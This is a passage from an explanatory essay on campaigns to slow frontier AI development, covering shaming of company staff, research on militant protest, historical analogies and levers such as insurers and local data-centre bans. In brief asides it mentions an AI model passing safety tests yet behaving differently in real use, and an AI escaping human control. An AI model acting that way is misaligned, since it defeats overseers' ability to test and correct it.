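Miller also thought laws against advanced AI would fail without moral condemnation behind them. Governments banned chemical weapons after the public had seen what mustard gas did in the First World War. American limits on cannabis weakened as the drug became more respectable. Police officers have to be willing to enforce a law against people with strong reasons to break it, and they are more willing if they think the law is right.

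In 2023 Miller predicted a backlash, and by 2025 he was urging people to create one by denouncing company staff as "traitors to our species". He included safety staff, whose work he described as public relations. He opposed violence, and he wanted to forgive employees who exposed their former employers and joined the campaign. He thought safety advocates had spent a decade trying friendly persuasion, yet AI had still advanced faster than the means of making it safe.

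He argues that safety researchers help make the race respectable, whatever their motives, because companies use their work to justify continuing it. If every safety researcher resigned and blamed the race, politicians who had assumed that the experts had things under control would have to reconsider. The two leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI resigned in 2024 and the company carried on, but two resignations are weak evidence of what a mass resignation would do.

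The companies could also pay their staff to put up with the shame. If shame made a job at an AI company feel $100,000 a year worse, a company with 1,000 researchers could make up for it with raises costing $100 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $13 billion that OpenAI took in during 2025. Some researchers would leave no matter how much they were paid, but they would probably be the ones with the strongest scruples.

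Investors have so far not behaved as Miller expected. Anthropic went public in November 2026 even though most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But Miller was writing about the period up to 2043, and people can worry about the speed of AI without thinking that its builders are wicked. The psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello has argued that attitudes to AI are turning from preferences into moral judgements, a change that Miller's argument depends on.

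### The case for keeping allies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with people in AI safety, made the opposite case in 2022. He asked readers to imagine oil executives and environmental activists as members of one "fossil fuel community" who went to the same parties. AI was like that, he wrote. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them the latest models and listened to their proposals, while oil companies offer climate activists nothing comparable. Safety advocates also needed to recruit AI researchers, who would be much harder to win over if they saw the movement as a threat to their way of life.

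Alexander also argued that shame would most hurt the companies most capable of feeling it, which he then thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a campaign slowed only those three, he argued, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would catch up, and Chinese companies might eventually overtake them all.

The same thing could happen inside a single company. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 researchers worry about the dangers and 800 do not. If a shaming campaign drives out half of the worried researchers and 5% of the rest, the company loses 140 people, or 14% of its researchers, and the worried share falls from 20% to about 12%. The campaign slows the company a little, but it also removes half of the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision. Miller would answer that these people were achieving nothing inside and could do more good by speaking out after they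 left.

Events since 2022 support only part of Alexander's case. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026 is the kind of influence he had in mind, and Anthropic delayed training a model by only six weeks. But OpenAI broke up its best-known safety team, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Alexander himself noted that hostile regulation had been effective against GM crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States.

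Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, added an argument about honesty in 2025. Moderates who want a company to adopt a safety measure have to convince its staff, who know the details and can point out mistakes, and both sides can learn from the conversation. Shlegeris thought radicals often saw AI companies as faceless villains and took little interest in how they differed.

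A former machine-learning engineer who volunteers for PauseAI disagreed with that description. He pointed out that the group's campaign over Google's late safety report was about a specific broken promise, and that the organisers had considered how Google's staff would feel about it. But he admitted that he struggled to have two-way conversations with people at the leading companies. PauseAI is far from Miller's position, so if one of its volunteers struggles with this, people who call company staff traitors will probably find it much harder.

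Other critics of Miller worried more about the public. One compared the strategy to militant vegans calling meat-eaters murderers, which forces onlookers to decide which side is behaving badly. Onlookers disapprove of the meat-eaters where most people are already vegetarian, as in parts of India, but side with them where hardly anyone is. Miller replied that most people already agreed with him about AI and only needed to realise it. His critic accepted that polls supported this, citing one in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. Another participant noted that AI differs from meat because most of the public have no part in building it, so condemning the builders does not accuse the audience.

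Miller's strategy could also weaken some of his own evidence. To argue that the danger was widely accepted, he cited a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI scientists and company executives. People who are unsure about a technical danger tend to look to experts, and many AI experts work or have worked for the companies. If campaigners persuade the public that these people are wicked, the public may also stop believing their warnings.

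Treating insiders as enemies could also make AI a partisan issue. Miller took his message to a conservative political conference, where he called AI developers traitors to the nation and to their faith. One critic thought he risked leading liberals to defend AI because conservatives had attacked it. People in both parties now worry about the pace of AI, and campaigners would lose an advantage if that changed.

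Several people in these debates were willing to tell researchers that their project was evil or might be an atrocity, but not that they were evil people. One cited Constance Lytton, a British suffragette who described policemen and even prison guards as good people and blamed their leaders. Condemning only the work is still shaming, but it doesn't treat researchers as enemies, because they can change sides without first admitting that they are evil.

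That freedom affects a company's decisions too. In the simple model of corporate concessions, the harm stops if the company gives in. Suppose a campaign would cost a company $50 million a year if it refused a safety measure. Accepting the measure would save that money if the campaign then stopped, but would save nothing if campaigners went on condemning everyone who works there whatever the company did. Miller could reply that he wants the companies to stop building advanced AI altogether, not to bargain over safety measures.

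### Should insiders stay and speak out?

Some people who want a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) take a middle position. They accept that a safety researcher may have good reasons to stay at a company, but want those who stay to say publicly that the whole race should stop, including their own employer's part in it. One advocate of this view reported hearing from several elected officials that they take company researchers' silence as a sign that the danger is not serious.

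This approach has an advantage over outside condemnation because people tend to give more credit to critics from inside a company, as the earlier experiment on protests at a retailer showed.

A researcher at Google DeepMind gave several reasons for not publicly supporting a ban. He doubted that any government would adopt one or carry it out well. He thought a few more names would add little, since well-known scientists such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton were already giving the same warning. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at the companies had joined in. Speaking out might also annoy colleagues and weaken his influence on the company's safety decisions. Companies usually decide which employees may talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and he expected that anyone who used those appearances to attack the industry would lose permission.

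The advocate replied that a dozen respected people at one company could make it acceptable for others, perhaps even executives, to say the same. He also thought that if a company silenced its safety researchers on this subject, it was using them to mislead the public and the researchers should leave. The DeepMind researcher agreed that staff should argue their case internally, for example in a company-wide memo.

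Other insiders had fewer reservations. A researcher who helps to improve Anthropic's models wrote publicly that a worldwide halt for a few decades would be much better than the present course. He regularly said such things at work and found that he suffered little for it. One OpenAI employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, but said he would happily support a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. Another disagreed with a ban but defended a colleague who had spoken in favour of one.

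These exchanges took place in 2025 on forums where people who worry about AI are heavily represented, so they can't show what most company staff think. Speaking out has probably become easier since then, because in November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly proposed limits on the pace or power of new models.

### What militants do to their own support

Researchers have tested how the public reacts to militant activists, mostly in experiments about climate change and animal rights. Participants read randomly varied descriptions of a protest and then say how much they support the people involved.

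*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. According to Psyciencia, they had 3,399 participants in total. In all six, people supported a movement less when its activists did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In five, people who reacted badly to the protesters also became less supportive of the cause. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral and felt less in common with the activists.

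The results are relevant to Miller's proposal because *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the work, lists inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. Calling thousands of engineers evil would presumably count as inflammatory rhetoric. But the experiments described in the published summary tested actions such as roadblocks, and people may object less to harsh words.

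Activists often misjudge these reactions. The same team surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They believed these tactics would win public support for their causes.

### What militants do for moderates

The militants may still help other groups. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), participants read about two groups from the same movement, one after the other. The first group's tactics and aims varied at random, while the description of the second, moderate group stayed the same, so any difference in support for the second group must have come from what people had read about the first.

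The first experiment had 1,116 participants and was about animal rights. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, poured animal blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment had 1,656 participants and was about climate change. Its militants damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

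| Average support | First group peaceful | First group militant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: the first group (out of 7) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: the moderate group (out of 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: the moderate group (out of 100) | 69.31 | 73.15 |

In the animal rights experiment, militancy reduced support for the group that used it about four times as much as it raised support for the moderates. A standard way to compare effects is to divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The moderate animal rights group's gain was (5.25 − 5.01) ÷ 1.7, or about 0.14. The climate experiment also gives about 0.14, while the militants' own loss was about 0.5. An effect of 0.14 is small. If you picked one reader from each version of the experiment at random, the one who had read about the militants would be the stronger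 supporter of the moderates only about 54% of the time.

The moderates gained because they looked more reasonable by comparison. Readers who had seen the militants rated the same moderate group as less radical and felt closer to it. This contrast came from the militants' tactics, and drastic demands alone generally did not produce it. When the first group only demanded an end to all use of fossil fuels within a year, for example, the moderates gained no significant support. A group that calmly demands a ban on advanced AI may therefore do little to help moderate groups in this way. The demand may also hurt the group itself, since the animal rights group that wanted to end all use of animal products scored 2.53 out of 7, against 4.46 for the one that wanted better farms and less meat-eating. That harm may be smaller for AI groups, because slowing AI is much more popular than giving up meat.

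Simpson and colleagues warn that their design makes this result more likely, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. In real life, someone might hear about a roadblock in March and a petition in June, and remember only that both came from the same movement.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, studied a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week climbing gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample just before the protests and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become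 warmer towards Friends of the Earth.

Most of that rise can't be traced to the protesters. In the team's first analysis, each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with a gain of 0.14 points in how closely people identified with Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.03 (0.21 × 0.14) of the 0.08-point gain. The UN climate conference, which began the day before the protests, is an obvious candidate for the rest.

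### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured support for different groups. Feinberg and colleagues asked mainly about the people using extreme tactics, while the other two studies asked about moderates in the same movement. Militants can lose support while moderates gain it, as happened in the animal rights experiment.

But some of the disagreement is real. The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, covered 8,001 people in France, nearly five times as many as the American climate experiment. It found no gain for a moderate group. Extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it more. Simpson and colleagues had found no such harm to the wider cause. Joly's survey experiment on activists who obstruct traffic, and two studies reported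 in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), are closer to Simpson's result. People disliked the protesters, but the researchers found no clear loss of support for the protesters' goals.

The moderates' response may explain part of this. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that militants helped a moderate group only if it publicly distanced itself from them. The details of each movement also seem to matter. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran one experiment about a British protest over university catering and another about an American protest against fracking. A violent wing increased support for the moderates in the first and reduced support for the radicals in the second.

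According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that militants can help or harm moderates, and are more likely to harm them if they use violence. The same article reports that German newspapers covered Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, mainly as a story about extremism and crime, and paid less attention to its demands. If campaigners call AI engineers evil, reporters could likewise write about the insult instead of the danger.

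Studies of a campaign's whole record are rarer. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the British public or policymakers against cutting emissions to net zero. The group's effect on support for the climate movement and on official restrictions on protest was less clear.

These results suggest that a militant AI group might help moderate ones slightly, if the public can tell them apart. That was easy with Friends of the Earth, which had been campaigning for half a century. AI groups are newer and less familiar, and PauseAI has already had to distance itself from the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home.

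### The effect on employees

None of these studies measured the effect on the people Miller wants to shame. The climate experiment described militants throwing stones at oil workers' cars, but its participants were members of the public, who were asked their opinion of the militants. It did not test whether oil workers would resign. The study of German drug companies comes closer, since it found that protest weakened executives who championed biotechnology, but it covered only decisions by senior management.

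Employees can respond to condemnation in at least three ways that matter for safety. They can raise concerns inside the company, resign, or pass information to outsiders. Being called a traitor might push someone to resign, but it might also make that person less willing to trust the accuser with a leaked document, or quicker to defend the employer to colleagues. Miller offers whistleblowers forgiveness to solve this problem, but the offer will work only if employees believe it, and he wants them to go through months of shame and ostracism first.

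An alignment researcher at OpenAI who read Miller's call in 2025 said that he took the risks of AI seriously and was open to talking to people who disagreed with him. But someone in the discussion had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, and much of the researcher's extended family had died in the Holocaust. He did not want to deal with people who made such comparisons, whether or not they boycotted him. Some others in the discussion thought he should have engaged with the argument, since they sincerely believed his work might kill everyone. They may have had a point, but the exchange still put off someone who shared their fears and had come to listen.

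The Anthropic researcher who favoured a worldwide halt said he would probably have resigned if he thought large numbers of people at other companies agreed with him, but he expected the others to carry on. Shaming does nothing about that worry, whereas a public count of employees willing to leave together might. If 500 researchers each promised to resign once 499 others had made the same promise, none of them would have to leave alone, though the companies could still try to replace them.

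The known resignations don't settle the question. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI a surge of supporters and is roughly what Miller hopes for from people who leave, though Coxon's words were aimed at the companies. It is unclear whether outside condemnation influenced the decision. Dario Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that some researchers choose employers partly by their conduct, and that companies notice. If so, criticism of a particular practice could drive recruits away from a company until it changed the practice. Condemning every AI company equally would give those recruits no reason to prefer the more careful ones.

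Researchers could test some of this fairly cheaply. They could show machine-learning students and company staff a message condemning either a company's decision or everybody who works there. They could then ask whether the readers would apply for a job at the company, raise a concern with a manager or speak to a journalist. People don't always do what they say in surveys, so it would also help to track which jobs the students took.

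## Which lessons carry over to AI companies?

Supermarkets could drop GM soya because ordinary soya was available, and DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because a treaty imposed them on its rivals too. Campaigners and AI company insiders who copy what worked elsewhere may fail if conditions like these are missing. The table compares seven such conditions.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Tobacco | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | AI in late 2026 |
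|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute for the product | Weakened bacteria, for many experiments | Yes for sprays, later for refrigerators | None comparable | Coal and gas, later wind and solar | Ordinary crops | Weaker or narrower models, for some uses |
| Few producers | No, many laboratories | Yes | Yes | Few reactor makers, many utilities | Yes | Few at the frontier, more a few months behind |
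| A third party that can refuse it | Funders, town councils, lenders | Shoppers, McDonald's | Almost none | State and local governments | Supermarkets | Local councils and insurers, with modest effect so far |
| A trigger event | Only scientists' warnings | The ozone hole | Leaked company papers | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Mad cow disease, which was unrelated | Hacking by AI agents, a public resignation |
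| A measurable hazard | Not in 1975 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some harm to wildlife, none found from eating | Abilities and incidents, but not the chance of catastrophe |
| Rivalry between states | Slight | Commercial | Slight | Slight | A trade dispute | Intense |
| Insiders who call the danger grave | Yes, at first | A few, from 1986 | Not in public | A few, who resigned | No | Yes, including chief executives |

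AI's position is unusually good on the last condition and unusually bad on state rivalry.

### Could anything replace a frontier model?

Manufacturers gave up CFCs faster where they had a substitute. Nothing else can do everything that a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) can do, but many customers don't need all of that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A company that uses AI to sort invoices would lose little by using a model that is four months behind.

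Weaker models are a poor substitute in terms of safety because they keep improving. Open-weight models match closed ones after about four months on average, so they would soon reach the level at which a closed model became dangerous, and nobody could recall the copies. By contrast, the HCFCs that replaced some CFCs did not become more harmful to the ozone layer over time. Switching to weaker models would therefore reduce the danger only if something also limited how capable those models could become.

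Narrower models are more promising. A system trained only to read X-rays can't plan a cyberattack, and such systems could preserve some of the medical and scientific benefits people hope for from AI. But they can't do the general work, such as writing software, that customers pay AI companies for. DuPont expected its replacements to sell for far more than CFCs, whereas an AI company that sold only X-ray readers would lose most of its revenue to any rival that kept selling a general model.

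DuPont wanted a rule that also bound its competitors, and that lesson carries over better. According to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic also asked for mandatory checks on AI when it delayed training its next model in November 2026. A law would make Anthropic's rivals bear similar costs. But DuPont changed its position when it expected strict regulation anyway, whereas Anthropic is asking for regulation from a president who prefers voluntary promises.

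### Would a treaty need China?

DuPont's foreign rivals were European companies from countries allied with the United States, but American AI companies worry most about Chinese rivals. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of four to fourteen months. Chinese developers also have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

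These figures weaken the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. A six-week delay by all the American companies would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A one-year pause would use up all of it if Chinese developers kept their old pace. But they might slow down too, because some of them learn from the outputs of American models.

A longer pause would require an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, which so far have agreed only to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they promised a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 19 November, President Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China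 Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their agreement to talk resembles the Vienna Convention, in which countries agreed to cooperate on ozone research before the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The United States could similarly restrict trade in advanced AI chips. Its latest curbs on them are already straining relations with China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). But those curbs do not depend on whether China accepts safety rules, so they give it no reason to join a treaty.

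### Can auditors do what INPO did?

INPO's inspectors had two advantages that the auditors in the 2026 White House accord lack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored them, and every reactor owner expected to suffer if another owner's reactor had an accident. Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, and no agency is responsible for punishing a company that fails its audit.

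*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes something closer to the nuclear system. It recommends that governments license independent organisations to check how companies manage AI, using common standards. Insurers could then tell careful customers from careless ones. If insurers refused to cover companies that failed the checks, the licensed organisations would have some of the power that INPO gained from the utilities' own insurer.

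AI companies' fortunes are less closely tied together than those of reactor owners. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring new rules for all of them. But unlike the utilities that founded INPO, AI companies compete for the same customers. For example, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

Congress could give frontier developers some stake in one another's safety by making them all contribute to the damages when one causes a disaster, as it did with reactor owners. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory liability insurance like the nuclear industry's. CSIS warns that the comparison has limits, because nuclear liability law covers about a hundred reactors in known places under a single regulator, while businesses of every kind use AI. That objection is weaker for training frontier models,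 which only a few companies do, in very large data centres.

### What biologists and cigarette makers can teach

The biologists at Asilomar depended mostly on public grants, so NIH could make their rules a condition of funding. AI companies compete for revenue and answer to investors, and no single funder can set conditions for all of them. The US government is a large customer, but in 2026 the Pentagon punished a supplier for insisting on limits.

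Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would hold back together. The participants gave up some prestige for seven months, but none of them stood to lose a business worth billions. The Cambridge ordinance is a better precedent for AI, as California's law on safety frameworks has shown.

The history of tobacco is a warning about who pays for safety research. The National Cancer Institute mistakenly relied on cigarette makers for evidence about their own products. AI companies likewise employ many of the researchers who study whether their models are safe, write their own risk reports and decide how much evidence outsiders may publish. Low-tar cigarettes did well only in machine tests, and an AI model could similarly pass a safety test and then behave differently in real use.

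But tobacco executives denied that their product killed people, while AI executives say openly that theirs might. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that an AI catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A leaked memo admitting that AI is dangerous would therefore reveal little. Leaks and lawsuits could still show what a particular model did in testing, or which warnings a company ignored.

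Openness about danger can also protect a company in court. An AI company could argue, as cigarette makers did, that its users knew the risks. That defence would work less well against bystanders, who never agreed to take those risks.

### Who could play the supermarkets' part?

Large business customers of AI companies have less bargaining power than British supermarkets had over their suppliers. CSIS reports that these customers often accept legal terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell frontier models. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, apart from some intellectual property claims. A business that pays $2 million a year could therefore recover at most $2 million of a $50 million loss from a faulty answer. Customers who can't get a supplier to pay for its mistakes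 are unlikely to get it to stop training larger models. Good open-weight models may give customers more bargaining power.

Insurers have gone further, with more than 60 filing in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies. CSIS cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) told insurance brokers that most of their clients hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

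Refusing insurance puts pressure on a company but doesn't tell it what to fix. Fire insurers did better by founding the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes, which most American states and cities later made law. A few insurers are now trying to do something similar for AI. Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of it, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. But such policies usually pay out no more than $25 million to $50 million.

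Insurers also have little financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. If a safety measure cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would save society $1 billion on average, but an insurer that would pay out at most $300 million would save only $3 million. Insurers are more likely to demand protection against frequent lawsuits than against a catastrophe, unless a law makes companies buy far more cover.

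Chip suppliers would have the most power if they chose to use it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. But chip companies earn more when AI companies train larger models, so they have a financial reason not to restrict sales. Governments can force them to refuse customers, as the United States already does to hold back China.

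Investors could also refuse to buy shares in AI companies, but they bought Anthropic's in November 2026 after reading its warnings. Campaigners can now buy shares too and press for changes at shareholder meetings, as PETA did with restaurant chains.

Local governments have rejected or paused data centre construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Voters then supported tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local measures decided by 4 November (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The following week, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until the end of June 2027.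 McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion.

The effect on computing power may be much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by those bans at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. Both sets of figures can be right, because opponents can stop a project without a formal ban, and a town can ban data centres that nobody planned to build there.

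Local opposition to data centres is also aimed at hazards other than unsafe models, mostly noise, water use and electricity bills. A company can meet those objections, or build in another town, without making any model safer. Like some of the fight against nuclear power, local opposition may make the technology a little rarer. Cambridge's council was able to regulate the biologists' own work because the laboratories were in the city, but a town with a data centre usually doesn't know which models run there.

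### Harrison's advice to protesters

Harrison's study of the GM protests ended with advice for AI campaigners, who Harrison thought relied too much on arguments about probability, such as the slogan that a 10% chance of extinction is too high. People protest when they are angry about an injustice that someone has committed. Harrison suggested attacking the hypocrisy of executives who warn of extinction but keep building, and the unfairness of letting a few of them decide for everyone.

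The study also recommended alliances, especially with artists whose work AI companies had used without permission. It advised groups to organise before a trigger event, which could be a disaster or a symbolic moment such as a strike by AI researchers. Harrison opposed sabotaging chip production but thought protesters should consider disrupting prominent AI events.

PauseAI's experience supports the advice on trigger events, since thousands of people joined the group within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The advice on injustice is riskier. Harrison acknowledged that confrontation could alienate sympathetic staff at AI companies, and that GM protesters had no such allies inside Monsanto. Accusing executives of hypocrisy could also discourage them from talking about the danger. Campaigners can reduce that risk by criticizing executives for continuing to build AI rather than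 for admitting that it is dangerous.

The strongest disagreement is over broad alliances. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would end up dropping extinction risk, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He argues that popular causes, such as stopping data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and that a badly run movement could damage experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will leave out the concerns of people who stay out of politics. Transformer adds that in a 2025 poll every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI, so campaigners who care about it may need allies to get it discussed at all.

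The votes on data centres show that ordinary local complaints can win far more support than any march about extinction has drawn, but the resulting rules don't deal with extinction. An alliance between local campaigners and people worried about extinction would serve both groups better if it asked for something they both wanted, such as a legal duty to report serious AI incidents.

Some of Harrison's reasoning is out of date. One of Harrison's reasons for optimism was that AI companies in 2023 probably spent less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had. They spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By the spring of 2026, a single network of political funds that supports the AI industry claimed to have raised the same amount, before adjusting for inflation. However, the main obstacle Harrison saw, a lack of political allies, has eased slightly. In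 February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

Harrison also doubted that consumer campaigns could stop AI development, partly because the companies weren't yet working for short-term profit. The companies now depend more on paying customers, so a boycott could hurt them more than in 2023. But many people use AI for free or inside other products, which would make it hard for them to boycott.

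### Why none of these histories may be a good guide

The first argument against relying on any of these histories is that restraint came slowly, while AI is advancing quickly. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and 45 between the tobacco companies' meeting at the Plaza Hotel and their settlement with the states. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since late 2025. Even the EU's new law on gene-edited crops will not apply until two years after it entered into force, more than three times as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

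More than a billion people already use AI, whereas Europeans rejected GM food before they had any reason to miss it. Tobacco also has more than a billion users, and most governments still allow its sale after seventy years of evidence of harm. AI companies also expect to keep much of the money their products make. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which utilities couldn't charge for, so no company had a full incentive to fight for the technology.

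Nuclear power stalled in the United States partly because demand for electricity had slowed, but demand for AI is growing fast. AI Impacts also notes that researchers can work on AI from almost anywhere, and that anyone with a trained model can send it across the world as a file. The older technologies allowed people to learn from failure. Utilities founded INPO after a meltdown that released little radiation, and the ozone layer is slowly healing. If an AI system escaped human control, people might not get the chance to recover and learn from it.

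AI Impacts nevertheless concludes that a long halt is possible without a world police state. It argues that rules can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on, and that innovation usually happens in a few places and doesn't simply move abroad when a government restricts it. Training frontier models also requires a lot of expensive hardware, which officials can track. People could keep using existing models under a limit on training new ones.

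Rules can come quickly when a draft or an earlier law already exists, as when NIH adopted interim rules the day after Asilomar and Germany returned to its nuclear exit within months of Fukushima. People who want limits on AI could draft a law, agree on tests and train inspectors before the next event that prompts calls for regulation.
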